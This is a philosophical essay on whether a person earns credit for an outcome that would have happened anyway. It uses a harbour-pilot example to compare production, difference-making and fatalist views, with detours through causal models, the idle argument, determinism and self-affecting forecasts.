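# Counterfactual accounts of agency: can you be credited with an outcome that was going to happen anyway?

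## Two meanings of "it would have happened anyway"

Counterfactual accounts of agency measure what a person contributed to an outcome by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that person had acted differently. Historians reason this way about generals, courts about negligent drivers, and charities about their own grants. Philosophers worked out much of the logic of these comparisons from the late 1960s on, mainly to explain causation. Statisticians developed parallel tools for measuring the effects of a drug or a year of schooling.

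When a person works for an outcome and gets it, someone may dispute their credit by saying that it would have happened anyway. The objector may mean that the outcome was certain, so that anyone with good information could have predicted it, or that it would have happened without that person. People easily confuse the two claims, but either can be true while the other is false.

### Two pilots

Ada and Ruth are harbour pilots, who board incoming ships and guide them through the last few miles of channel. One morning they guide similar ships with equal skill. A good forecaster, who knew that both women would be working, had given each ship a 98% chance of arriving safely, and both do. The only difference is that Ruth's ship carried a relief pilot who was ready to take over. Without Ruth, her ship would still have had a 97% chance of arriving safely, while Ada's ship would have had only a 10%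 chance without her because nobody on board could replace her.

How much credit each pilot earns depends on which of three views we take. On the *production view*, a person earns credit for an outcome she actually steered events to, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Ada and Ruth gave the same helm orders to the same effect, so they earn the same credit. On the *difference view*, a person earns credit only for what would have been missing without her, so Ada earns 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 and Ruth earns 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. On the *fixed-forecast view*, which is related to the ancient idle argument, effort is illusory once the outcome is settled or a forecaster can reliably predict it, so neither pilot earns credit. The three views would still differ if the 98% were raised to 99.9%, so the disagreement doesn't depend on 98% falling short of certainty.

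| | Ada (no relief) | Ruth (relief pilot aboard) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of safe arrival | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance of safe arrival if the pilot does nothing | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Credit on the production view | full | full |
| Credit on the difference view | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Credit on the fixed-forecast view | none | none |

The forecast and the steering are the same in the two cases. The cases differ only in the chance of arrival without the pilot, which matters only on the difference view.

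The production and difference views have counterparts in the philosophy of causation. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations between events. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred if the cause had not. The other is production, in which the cause brings about the effect. Hall thinks production runs through a continuous chain of intermediate events, while dependence needs no such chain and can even hold between an effect and something that failed to happen. He discusses an example from Jonathan Bennett in which heavy April rain saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning then sets it alight in June. Without the rain there would have been no forest left to burn in June, so the June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not produce it. Ruth's case is the reverse, because she produced an arrival that hardly depended on her.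 Hall's subject is causation rather than credit, and someone could accept both of his relations and still hold that only one of them earns praise.

### Forecasts, counterfactuals and baselines

A *forecast* is a probability for the outcome given everything known, including the effort that the person will make. The forecaster gave Ada's ship a 98% chance of safe passage partly because Ada would be on the bridge. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as that Ada's ship would probably have run aground if she had done nothing. A forecast of the actual passage, however good, can't settle whether such a statement is true. Since Ada was certain to be at work, the 98% is compatible with any chance of safe passage without her, even 99%, in which case she made things slightly worse.

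An unlikely outcome can also fit one meaning and not the other. If a ship in a hurricane has a 5% chance of reaching port whether the pilot is working or asleep, its arrival is far from certain, but the pilot's work does not improve the odds.

Counterfactuals are harder to pin down than forecasts because somebody has to decide what stays the same in the imagined situation. Collins, Hall and Paul illustrate this in *Counterfactuals and Causation* with a match. It would light if struck, but it does not follow that it would light if struck in a room with no oxygen. The background facts held fixed can change from one "if" to another, and context often determines them. They repeat Quine's example that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used either the atom bomb or catapults, depending on what one has in mind.

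For questions of credit, the relevant imagined situation is the *no-effort case*, in which the person does not make the effort and everything else is specified. This detail is needed because "without Ada" could describe two situations. The 10% for Ada's ship applies if she is aboard and does nothing. If she had called in sick the evening before, the harbour office would presumably have sent a colleague, and the ship would have been about as safe as it was with her.

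A *baseline* is whatever one compares the actual outcome with to measure a contribution, and making no effort is only one possible baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay on how to quantify the steering of outcomes, starts from a "default distribution", which can stand for beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. Suppose an average licensed pilot would have given Ada's ship a 96% chance. Ada then adds 0.02 compared with the average pilot and 0.88 compared with doing nothing. A harbour authority needs the 0.88 figure to decide whether to have pilots at all, and the 0.02 figure to decide whether to hire Ada or somebody else.

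The *outcome* also has to be described at a stated level of detail. Ruth adds 0.01 if the outcome is "the ship arrives safely", but nearly all of it depended on her if the outcome is "the ship ties up at ten past two" and the relief pilot would have taken half an hour longer. The philosopher David Lewis worried about this in a passage Hall quotes, where a doctor keeps a patient alive until 4:12 who would otherwise have died at 4:08. If the time of a death is essential to it, the doctor caused the death the patient actually died, which Lewis thought absurd. Hall replies that the case is less decisive than it looks, since on reflection the doctor's work may well be among the many unremarkable causes of that particular death. When assigning credit, the description has to be fixed before anyone calculates the difference a person made, because redescribing what she achieved can inflate or shrink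 that difference.

### A causal model of the passage

A *causal model* makes these choices explicit. It consists of a set of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. Three variables are enough for the pilots. *Steers* is 1 if the pilot guides the ship and 0 if she does nothing. *Relief* is 1 if a relief pilot takes over and 0 if not. *Arrives* is 1 if the ship gets in safely. The rules are:

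- On Ada's ship, Relief = 0.
- On Ruth's ship, Relief = 1 − Steers, so the relief pilot takes over exactly when Ruth does nothing.
- On both ships, the probability that Arrives = 1 is 0.98 if Steers = 1. If Steers = 0 it is 0.97 when Relief = 1 and 0.10 when Relief = 0.

The ships differ only in the rule for Relief. That morning, the rule yields 0 on both ships because both pilots were steering. Logs of every order and turn on the two passages would be identical.

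An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the system and cuts it off from its usual causes, while all the other equations stay in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses that this outside causal process need not involve human action, so a sudden fainting fit would count. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, *do*(Steers = 0) is the intervention that makes the pilot do nothing.

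The forecast is P(Arrives = 1), the probability of arrival with the model left as it is. Since both pilots will certainly steer, it equals 0.98 on each ship. The probability of arrival if the pilot is idle by intervention, P(Arrives = 1 | *do*(Steers = 0)), comes from an altered model. Delete whatever normally determines Steers, write in 0, and work through the remaining rules. On Ada's ship Relief stays at 0 and the answer is 0.10. On Ruth's ship Relief switches to 1 and the answer is 0.97. (Keep the relief pilot in his bunk by a further intervention and Ruth's ship drops to 10% as well, so it matters whether the no-effort case lets him respond.)

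If each pilot has a 1% chance of collapsing before she starts, the forecast for Ada's ship is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 97.1%, and the forecast for Ruth's is about 98.0%. Even with this allowance for accidents, the forecasts differ by only about one percentage point, although Ada's work has 88 times the effect of Ruth's.

Records of ships whose pilots did nothing give a third quantity, P(Arrives = 1 | Steers = 0), the chance of arrival given that somebody *observed* an idle pilot. Using it in place of the intervention can mislead badly. Suppose that one day in five is calm, that an unguided ship arrives half the time on calm days and never on others, and that pilots leave the helm alone only on calm days. The harbour's records will then show idle pilots arriving 50% of the time. Making a pilot idle on a day picked at random gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0, which is 10%. The figures differ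 because pilots in the records were idle only when it was calm, and an intervention removes that link between weather and idleness. Randomised drug trials use the same method. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the patients' health and income cannot influence who gets it. To measure the 10% properly, a harbour would have to choose at random which ships went in unguided, so in practice it would presumably have to estimate the figure.

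Intervening also rules out reasoning backwards from Ada's inaction to its cause, such as arguing that if she had done nothing, it could only have been because the port was closed, and then the ship would have been safe at anchor. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual and usually set it aside. Lewis imagined history running just as it did until shortly before the moment in question, when a "small miracle", a tiny violation of natural law, makes the difference. He meant the method to work in a world whose laws determine everything in advance, so we can still consider the case where Ada makes no effort even if the actual outcome was inevitable.

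The figures 0.88 and 0.01 compare probabilities before the voyage, but people usually argue about credit afterwards, when they know that the ship arrived. Of a hundred ships like Ada's, 98 arrive with her aboard and 10 would arrive without her. Up to two of those 10 might be ships she loses, so between 88 and 90 of the 98 ships that arrive, roughly 90 to 92%, would have been lost without her. For Ruth the count is between 1 and 3 of the 98. The model cannot narrow these ranges, because nobody sees the same voyage both with the pilot and without her. This gives some statisticians a reason to avoid such questions. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the competing formal frameworks, describes a decision-theoretic approach that keeps causal reasoning within the observable world and makes no reference to counterfactual quantities, although the review concentrates on frameworks that do model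 hypothetical outcomes or interventions. A statistician who takes the decision-theoretic approach can still advise a harbour on whether to employ pilots, but has reason not to ask whether a ship that arrived would have been lost without its pilot, which the difference view needs to establish.

### Causing, being responsible, adding

Arguments about credit often treat three questions as one: whether the person caused the outcome, whether she is responsible for it, and how much she added.

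Many things can count as causes of an outcome. Hall uses what he calls an egalitarian notion of cause, on which a full list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning. In this sense, Ruth's orders, the tide and the engine were all among the causes of her ship's arrival. Her case is one of *preemption*, in which one cause brings about the outcome before a backup can. Philosophers have had a lot of trouble with preemption because the outcome would have happened even without the cause that produced it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews six families of account and concludes that none supplies a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some help to separate several useful causal concepts.

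Responsibility is a separate question, and the word has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain blamed the exceptional winter storms, a criminal court held him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remained morally responsible for many deaths. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* lists the four senses Hart drew from the story: the duties that come with a role, causal responsibility, liability, and the capacity to answer for one's conduct. The storms can be responsible only in the causal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* likewise separates causal from moral responsibility, which concerns whether a person bears the right relation to her actions for others to hold her accountable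 for them. Role responsibility may not require causation. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a captain who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, including things he played no part in.

How much someone added to an outcome's chances is a matter of degree and always depends on the baseline. Ruth plainly caused the outcome but added very little. A person's conduct can also deserve attention even if they added nothing. Suppose that Ruth's relief pilot, unknown to anyone, was drunk throughout the passage. He did nothing to bring the ship in and added nothing to its chances, but he failed in his duty. His drunkenness also raises what Ruth added from 0.01 to close to Ada's 0.88, although Ruth did nothing differently.

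### What counts as agency

In the philosophy of action, *agency* usually means the capacity to act intentionally, or the exercise of that capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It also covers unintentional actions, if they derive from intentional ones. For example, someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar she didn't know was there, and alerting the burglar is still something she did. On this conception, whether a being is an agent depends on how its actions relate to its reasons and intentions, not on what would have happened without it.

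A wider sense of agency depends on results and doesn't require intention. In the essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a powerful intelligence as something one expects to steer reality towards outcomes that rank higher in its preferences. He proposes to measure the steering by how small a target it hits within how large a space of possibilities. An autopilot that reliably brings ships to the right berth can count as steering in this sense, even if no one has decided whether it has beliefs or desires. An even looser usage, which counts anything that affects anything else as an agent, doesn't help us decide who deserves credit for an outcome, because it would include the tide and the channel buoys.

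Ada and Ruth are equally agents in the intentional sense. They knew the same things, wanted the same thing and acted on it in the same way, and the man waiting in the next cabin doesn't change that. In the steering sense, whether they are equally agents depends on which possibilities we compare the outcome with. If we count all the places where a ship might end up, including the rocks and the mudbanks, the two pilots hit equally small targets. If we count only the places where each ship would probably have ended up without its pilot, Ada still hit a small target, but Ruth didn't, because her ship would very likely have reached its berth anyway.

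## Whether a reliable forecast makes effort pointless

The fixed-forecast view, which denies credit to both pilots, assumes that a settled outcome makes effort pointless. This idea is very old, and the best-known argument for it is about a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor.

### The idle argument

Cicero gives the argument in *On Fate*, a dialogue of 44 BC that The Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. It has four steps:

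1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Greek philosophers called this the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fate", since the reasoning is the same if we replace "you are fated to recover" with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover". We could also replace it with a perfect forecast that you will recover.

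The third-century theologian Origen parodies the argument in *Contra Celsum*. If you are fated to have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. If you are fated not to have them, you won't have them either way. So there is no point in sleeping with a woman. Because the parody has the same form as the argument and an absurd conclusion, it shows that the form is faulty, though not where the fault lies.

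The fault is in the words "whether or not". Suppose you will recover. Then the statement "either you call a doctor or you recover" is true, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Logicians often treat "if you don't call a doctor, you recover" as equivalent to that statement, and on this weak reading step 1 is true. But it describes only what actually happens. It does not follow that you *would* recover without calling a doctor, since you may recover only because the doctor gives you the right drug. The conclusion follows only if step 1 is read as this stronger claim, which nobody has given us a reason to believe.

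A fatalist can restate the argument without the troublesome words. Recovery is worth 100 to you, say, and calling the doctor costs 20. If you are going to recover, you end up with 80 if you call and 100 if you don't. If you aren't, you end up with −20 if you call and 0 if you don't. Either way you are 20 better off not calling, so you shouldn't call.

The arithmetic is right, but the advice depends on the hidden assumption that calling has no effect on whether you recover. If you have a 90% chance of recovery with a doctor and a 30% chance without one, calling is worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 and not calling is worth 30. If your chance is 30% either way, calling is worth 10 and not calling is worth 30, so the fatalist's advice is sound. Whether to call therefore depends on how much the doctor would improve your chances, and you can't learn that from the fact that the outcome is settled.

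### Chrysippus and the boxer

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not answer the argument by denying that it is fated whether you recover. According to Cicero, he replied by dividing facts into simple and complex ones. It is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. It is a complex fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, and nobody can sensibly add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, if someone predicts that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events co-fated, because they are fated only together with the actions and circumstances that lead to them. On his view, your calling the doctor is fated just as much as your recovery is.

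Chrysippus gives a better example, which the Christian bishop Eusebius preserves in *Praeparatio Evangelica* (translated by E. H. Gifford, 1903). Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will come out of a fight without a scratch. Chrysippus says it would be absurd to advise Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down because of this, since the prediction was based on how carefully he guards himself. The harbour forecaster likewise knew that Ada would be on the bridge when she gave Ada's ship a 98% chance. Anyone who stops trying because of such a forecast removes one of the things the forecaster relied on.

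Chrysippus has a good answer to the argument for idleness, but we can't use his distinction to work out which outcomes are simple and which are complex. To find out whether calling a doctor helps with a particular illness, we would have to compare patients who have doctors with similar patients who don't. His own example of a simple fact is also doubtful, since people can often affect which day they die.

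Origen adds that foretelling an event does not cause it. Celsus, a pagan critic of Christianity, had argued that if Jesus was a god and foretold his betrayal, then the betrayal had to happen and Jesus was to blame for it. Origen replies that the betrayal would have happened even if nobody had predicted it, and that Judas could have shown mercy and didn't. He accepts Celsus's claim that the predicted events must "by all means" come to pass if it means only that they will happen, but not if it means that they could not have failed to happen. This answer works well for forecasts that the people concerned never hear or don't act on. Announced forecasts need separate treatment because they can change what people do.

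### Certain outcomes and impervious outcomes

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft dated April 2026, offers a clearer version of the distinction that Chrysippus was after, and one that doesn't involve fate. An outcome is *certain* for you if you have no doubt that it will happen. It is *impervious* to your efforts if it doesn't depend on what you decide. The two can come apart in both directions:

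| | Impervious to your decisions | Dependent on your decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | You will die some day | You will marry the partner you are sure you will choose |
| Uncertain | A genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing you do alters the chance | You may pass an exam if you study |

Hieronymi's own cases fill three of the boxes, and the exam represents most of what people ordinarily work for. She recommends what she calls the fatalistic attitude towards an impervious outcome, which means accepting that the outcome doesn't depend on your decisions and planning around it. This attitude is right for the genetic condition, even though nobody knows how it will turn out. It is wrong for the marriage, however certain you are of it, because a person who was certain of her wedding and therefore made no decision about it would presumably not get married.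 Hieronymi allows an exception for desperate cases, such as a swimmer with no hope of reaching the shore, who may still reasonably swim for it.

Ada and Ruth were both almost certain to arrive, but Ada's arrival depended on her piloting and Ruth's hardly did, because there was a relief pilot in the next cabin. If anyone's effort that morning was nearly pointless, it was Ruth's.

Hieronymi argues against a tradition, inherited from Kant, which holds that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints, so you can't regard your own act as certain while you are deciding whether to do it. She agrees that a prediction never amounts to a decision. You predict that you will lose a match by looking at evidence that your opponent is better, and you decide to throw it by considering what you would gain from losing. But she thinks the difference is between two questions and the reasons that bear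 on them, and that a person can consider both at once. You might decide to throw the match *because* you predict you will lose anyway and want to save your strength.

Hieronymi's opponent may object that you are certain you will marry your partner only because you have already decided to. Your certainty then comes from the decision, so you can't have it while you still have to decide. Hieronymi partly concedes this. If you predict your choice from the same facts that will persuade you to make it, you may well find that you have made it. So she turns to cases in which your certainty comes from somebody else. A close friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement completely, but you have not yet come to see the reasons as she expects you to. As you slowly come round, you don't need to forget her prediction, and if anything you grow surer that she knows you well.

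In a more fanciful case, you pay neuroscientists to ensure, through a chip in your brain, that you will decide at 7:30 every morning to go for a walk. One cold morning you decide to stay on the couch, though you are still sure that the scientists will somehow change your mind. At 7:30 you think you may as well go, and you go. Hieronymi sees no moment at which you had to lose confidence in the scientists to make the decision.

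Another objection is that anyone making a decision must see the future as open, and that a future can't be both open and certain. She answers that "open" here can only mean that the outcome depends on your decision, and you can believe that while being sure what you will decide. You also don't have to seriously imagine the alternative. When you settle whether twice two is four, you rule out "no" without imagining a world in which it is correct. Her opponent may reply that you can't be confident about an act that depends on a decision you are still making. She answers that you can, if you are confident about the decision.

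These replies rest on how natural her cases seem, and they don't disprove the claim that the walker must lose sight of the prediction for an instant at 7:30. But this matters less for disputes about credit than it may seem, because the harbour master judges Ada's work after the voyage and isn't making her decisions. He can be certain of the result and still ask how much it depended on her, even if she could not have deliberated while certain of it.

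Forecasts of our own behaviour can reasonably change what we do. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, knows that he won't write the review an editor wants from him, and Hieronymi thinks he should decline the invitation. But she also discusses Stephen White's case of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre predicts that he will betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while he can gain from it. White and Hieronymi both reject his excuse that it would have happened anyway. Pierre may use the prediction to limit the harm, for instance by telling the secret now because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do far more damage. But he may not use it to gain something he would have had to forgo if he were trustworthy.

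### What fatalists claim

The fatalism that has looked easy to refute so far is the view that human choice and action have no influence on future events. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, lists this view among the meanings of the word and calls it barely coherent on the face of it. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects that this refutes something philosophical fatalists never asserted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually mean that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. A fatalist of this kind can agree that the doctor cured you while denying that you could have failed to call him.

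One route to this conclusion starts from truth alone. If it was true in 1900 that there would be a sea battle on the first day of 2100, then, the fatalist argues, nobody after 1900 could prevent the battle. The lecture notes *Fatalism* identify a simple fallacy here. It is necessary that if there will be a battle, there will be a battle, but it does not follow that if there will be a battle, the battle is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle's classic version of the argument, which he discussed without accepting, probably relies instead on the idea that a statement can be true at a time only if the state of the world at that time makes it true. The encyclopedia offers a counterexample in which someone says in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum will win the Grand National next year. Red Rum won in 1973, so we would naturally say that the person was right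 in 1972, without supposing that the win was inevitable. On this more natural view of truth, the race made the prediction true, and the prediction did not constrain the race.

The philosopher Richard Taylor published a more careful argument in 1962. He imagined a naval commander who has two possible orders. One would ensure a battle tomorrow and the other would ensure that there is none. *Wallace, Free Choice, and Fatalism* (2015) reduces the argument to four lines, which come to this:

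1. If there will be a battle tomorrow, it is not in the commander's power to give the order that would ensure peace.
2. If there will be no battle tomorrow, it is not in his power to give the order that would ensure a battle.
3. Either there will be a battle tomorrow or there won't.
4. So one of the two orders is not in his power.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Taylor supports the first two with the principle that nobody can perform an act if a condition necessary for it is missing, at that time or any other. Peace tomorrow is a necessary condition for giving an order that ensures it, so by this principle nobody can give that order if there will be a battle.

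The principle is plausible for conditions like oxygen, since a person without oxygen can't go on living, whatever he decides. But tomorrow's peace is missing because the commander orders a battle, and it is hard to see how a consequence of his choice could have prevented him from choosing otherwise. Once we know that the battle took place, we can infer that he did not give the peaceful order, but not whether he was able to give it.

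Taylor later argued more directly from truth. He said that if John shaved this morning, the power not to shave would have been a power to make a true statement false, which nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody can turn a true statement false, but that John didn't need that power. He only needed to be able not to shave, and if he hadn't shaved, the statement "John shaved" would have been false all along.

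Even if Taylor were right, his argument could not show that effort is pointless, because his story assumes that each order *ensures* its result. The commander who orders a battle brings it about by ordering it, so on the production view he would keep his credit unless credit also requires the power to have done otherwise.

### The consequence argument

Ancient critics of Chrysippus saw that his reply did not answer this question about power. Cicero reports that the sceptic Carneades thought the idle argument careless and offered a different one. Carneades argued that if everything has prior causes, everything happens in one closely knit web, so everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. The critic whom Eusebius quotes against Chrysippus argued that if an outside cause made me careful, I deserve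 no praise when my care saves my cloak from being lost, because saving it was not really my doing.

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which he set out most fully in 1983, is the best-known modern version. It assumes determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature or about what happened before there were people. If determinism is true, everything we do now follows from those two things, and nobody has any choice about the fact that it follows. So nobody has any choice about what we do now. The argument needs the principle that lack of choice carries over from premises to what follows from them, and many critics focus on that step. Others question what it means to be unable to change the past.

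*Fischer and Fate* discusses a precise version of the idea that the past is fixed, which it credits to the philosopher John Martin Fischer. On this version, you can't perform an act if some fact about the past would not have held had you performed it. The principle fits the fact that we can't do anything today that would undo the Yankees' victory in the 1927 World Series. Whether it also rules out every act we don't perform depends on what would have been different if we had performed it, and philosophers disagree about that.

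Van Inwagen's argument is about the ability to do otherwise. He does not claim that our actions have no effects, and his premises don't imply it. If the past and the laws of nature made it inevitable that Ada would steer, they made the ship's arrival inevitable *through* her steering, and it can still be true that the ship would have run aground had she done nothing. The argument also gives no reason to choose idleness over work, since it applies equally to a pilot who stays in bed. Experimenters have tested whether ordinary people who read about determined worlds distinguish being unable to do otherwise from having no effect on what happens.

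The argument does threaten credit if credit requires the ability to do otherwise, but then the forecast is irrelevant. In a deterministic world, a pilot whose success astonished everybody would be in the same position as Ada, and nobody would deserve praise or blame. So van Inwagen's argument doesn't help somebody who wants to deny Ada credit because her success was predictable, while crediting others whose success was a surprise.

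### What would have happened in a deterministic world

To reply that the ship would have run aground without Ada's work, we need a counterfactual that is true even though the past and the laws left her no other course. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains why this is awkward. Two claims seem true of any choice you make:

- If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
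- If you had chosen differently, the universe would still have begun in the same way.

Now suppose the laws are deterministic, so that the same beginning and unbroken laws produce the same history in every detail. If both claims are true, and we may combine them in the usual way, then if you had chosen differently, everything would have been just as it was, including your choice. That is absurd, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

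Lewis gave up the claim about laws by allowing a small miracle. Gallow reports that Cian Dorr, in 2016, instead gave up the claim about the beginning, holding that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. A third option is to deny that anything would have been different. A defender of the fixed-forecast view would need this option, because it implies that nothing depends on anybody's choice. Gallow points out that it is a serious problem even for people who think that nobody is free in a deterministic world, because many good scientific explanations rely on facts about what would have happened otherwise. If nothing would ever have been different, we could no longer explain a shipwreck by the storm or a safe arrival by the pilot.

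Gallow keeps both claims but gives up the rule for combining them. Under that rule, if two things would each have been true, then whatever they together guarantee would also have been true. His account starts with a structure of causal influences and holds fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the remote past, so each would have been the same had you chosen differently.

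He supports this with two bets. You are certain that the world is deterministic and that no miracle will ever happen. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Obviously you should take A. But on causal decision theory you should choose the act that would bring about the best expected result, and if Lewis's counterfactuals are used to work out those results, B is better whichever bet you are going to take. If you are going to take A, you get $10, but had you taken B there would have been a miracle and you would have got $11. If you are going to take B, you get $1, but had you taken A there would have been a miracle and you would have got nothing.

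A matching bet on the initial conditions of the universe raises the same problem for Dorr's theory. Some philosophers reply that these bets aren't genuine decisions, or are too strange for us to trust our judgements about them, so they don't settle the matter. But the bets do show that the choice between theories has practical consequences when you bet on the laws or the remote past.

The pilots are not betting on either. On Lewis's account, a tiny violation of the laws of nature leaves Ada idle at the helm, and the ship hits the same mudbank. On Dorr's account, the universe starts slightly differently, and the ship still hits the mudbank provided the tide, the weather and the channel are as they were. On Gallow's account, we hold the tide and the channel fixed because Ada's choice has no influence on them, which is also how the intervention in the causal model works. The three accounts differ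 about what else we must imagine, but none gives us a reason to think the ship would have been safe.

If the world is deterministic, the 98% chance that the ship arrives with Ada and the 10% chance that it arrives without her reflect what the forecaster doesn't know. For any particular voyage, a perfect forecaster would replace each number with 0% or 100%. The forecaster would find that on most voyages the ship arrives with Ada and is lost without her, and that on a few she makes no difference. With better information, we could tell more exactly when the pilot's effort mattered, but we would have no reason to believe that it never did.

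### Agency as unpredictability

Another defence of the fixed-forecast view holds that prediction itself undermines agency. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a discussion forum post, proposes that agency, the capacity to act and make choices, in many cases comes from the observer's failure to explain and predict. A user whose program malfunctions feels that the computer has a mind of its own, while the programmer sees a bug. Characters in a computer game seem less like agents as a player learns to predict them. The post suggests that humans would be automatons to a being that could predict them perfectly. The uncertainty it describes is the inability to make any useful prediction, which differs from randomness because someone who knows that a coin is fair can still make a useful prediction about it.

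This is partly true as psychology. One commenter describes becoming so good at a fighting game that his friends' habits made them feel like computer opponents, until a stronger player told him that he too played like a robot. Others give reasons to doubt that this feeling shows whether someone has agency. A player whose moves are predictable may look stupid, but she still chooses them. Another commenter programmed a simulated robot that hunts for food. He knows exactly how it works and is willing to credit it with a limited form of agency. He also suspects that the weak players seemed robotic because their moves were predictably wrong, not just predictable. An expert who could foresee good moves from them might have admired their thinking.

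The author accepts that agency, on this proposal, is relative to the observer, with no further fact about who has it. Agency in this sense is a poor basis for credit. Suppose an experienced forecaster on the quay gives Ada's ship a 98% chance and a newcomer beside him has no idea what will happen. Ada would be more of an agent to the newcomer than to his colleague, and she would lose agency as the newcomer learned his job, although nothing on the bridge had changed. Some numerical measures of steering similarly fall to zero under a perfect forecast, but only because they take the forecast as the baseline.

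The proposal also fails to distinguish the outcome from the steps towards it. A forecaster may be sure that Ada will bring the ship in without being able to predict any of her helm orders. The result is predictable largely because she adjusts to the wind and current. An observer who treated predictable results as a sign that nobody was acting would tend to overlook the most competent people.

The commenters discuss at length a tornado that seems to chase someone. One argues that if it kept following her whichever way she ran, that would be evidence that something was steering it. The author replies that her movements might be disturbing the air and drawing the tornado after her, without it having any purpose. Both are asking what causes the pursuit and how it responds to her movements, which is a more promising way to look for agency than asking whether she was surprised.

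### Forecasts that people hear

Announcing a forecast can change the chance of the predicted outcome, because the forecast may encourage people, frighten them or make them lazy. In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether a published election forecast can still be right when people react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same about public forecasts of social events in general.

Suppose volunteers are collecting signatures for a petition, and they relax when they hear they are likely to succeed. If someone announces that their chance of reaching their target is *f*, their actual chance becomes 0.9 − 0.4*f*.

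| Announced chance | Actual chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the forecaster announces 90%, the forecast turns out too high, because the volunteers ease off and their chance drops to 54%. If she announces 0%, it turns out too low, because their chance is then 90%. To be accurate, the announced figure *f* has to equal the chance that results from announcing it, so *f* = 0.9 − 0.4*f*, which makes *f* about 0.643. A forecaster who didn't know the formula could find this number by trial and error, if she could revise her announcement and the volunteers responded afresh each time. Starting at 90%, she would observe 54%, announce that, observe 68.4%, announce that, and observe 62.6%. The error would shrink to two-fifths of its previous size each round.

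Suppose the volunteers' chance is 20% if they do nothing and rises evenly to 90% at full effort. If *e* is their effort on a scale from 0 to 1, their chance is 0.2 + 0.7*e*. The formula 0.9 − 0.4*f* then means that they choose an effort of about 1 − 0.57*f*. When they hear a forecast of 64%, they work at about 63% of full effort, which brings their chance to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.63, or about 64%. The forecast is accurate because it allows for the work they will do after hearing it. If they took it as proof that they couldn't affect the outcome and did nothing, their chance would fall to 20%. On the difference view, their effort therefore adds about 0.44 to their chance, and the forecast's accuracy doesn't reduce that.

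An accurate announcement exists whenever the actual chance changes smoothly with the announced one. At an announcement of 0% the actual chance can't be lower than the announced one, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. If people react abruptly, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose the volunteers work hard when they hear any figure below 60%, which gives them an 80% chance, and give up when they hear 60% or more, which gives them a 30% chance. Every possible announcement is then wrong. This doesn't show that their behaviour is unpredictable, because a forecaster who knew exactly how they would react could still make a correct forecast and not announce it.

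A forecaster may also have more than one accurate forecast to choose from. A campaign whose donors give only to likely winners might have a 10% chance if she announces 10% and a 90% chance if she announces 90%, so either forecast would be correct. Origen's principle that foretelling an event doesn't cause it fails here, because her choice of which number to publish changes the campaign's chance by 80 percentage points. Her contribution to the outcome is then in question too, although the campaign's workers may still have had to do everything the donors paid for.

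Origen's own example, the oracle given to Laius, is a more useful kind of forecast. In the lines he quotes from Euripides, the oracle warns Laius not to have children, because a son of his would kill him. Origen infers that Laius was able to refrain, since otherwise the warning would have had no purpose. Laius could learn from the warning what would happen if he had children, which he could not have learned from a plain forecast of his death. Likewise, the volunteers would learn more about whether to go on working from the 20% than from the 64%.

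## Causing an outcome that a backup would have produced

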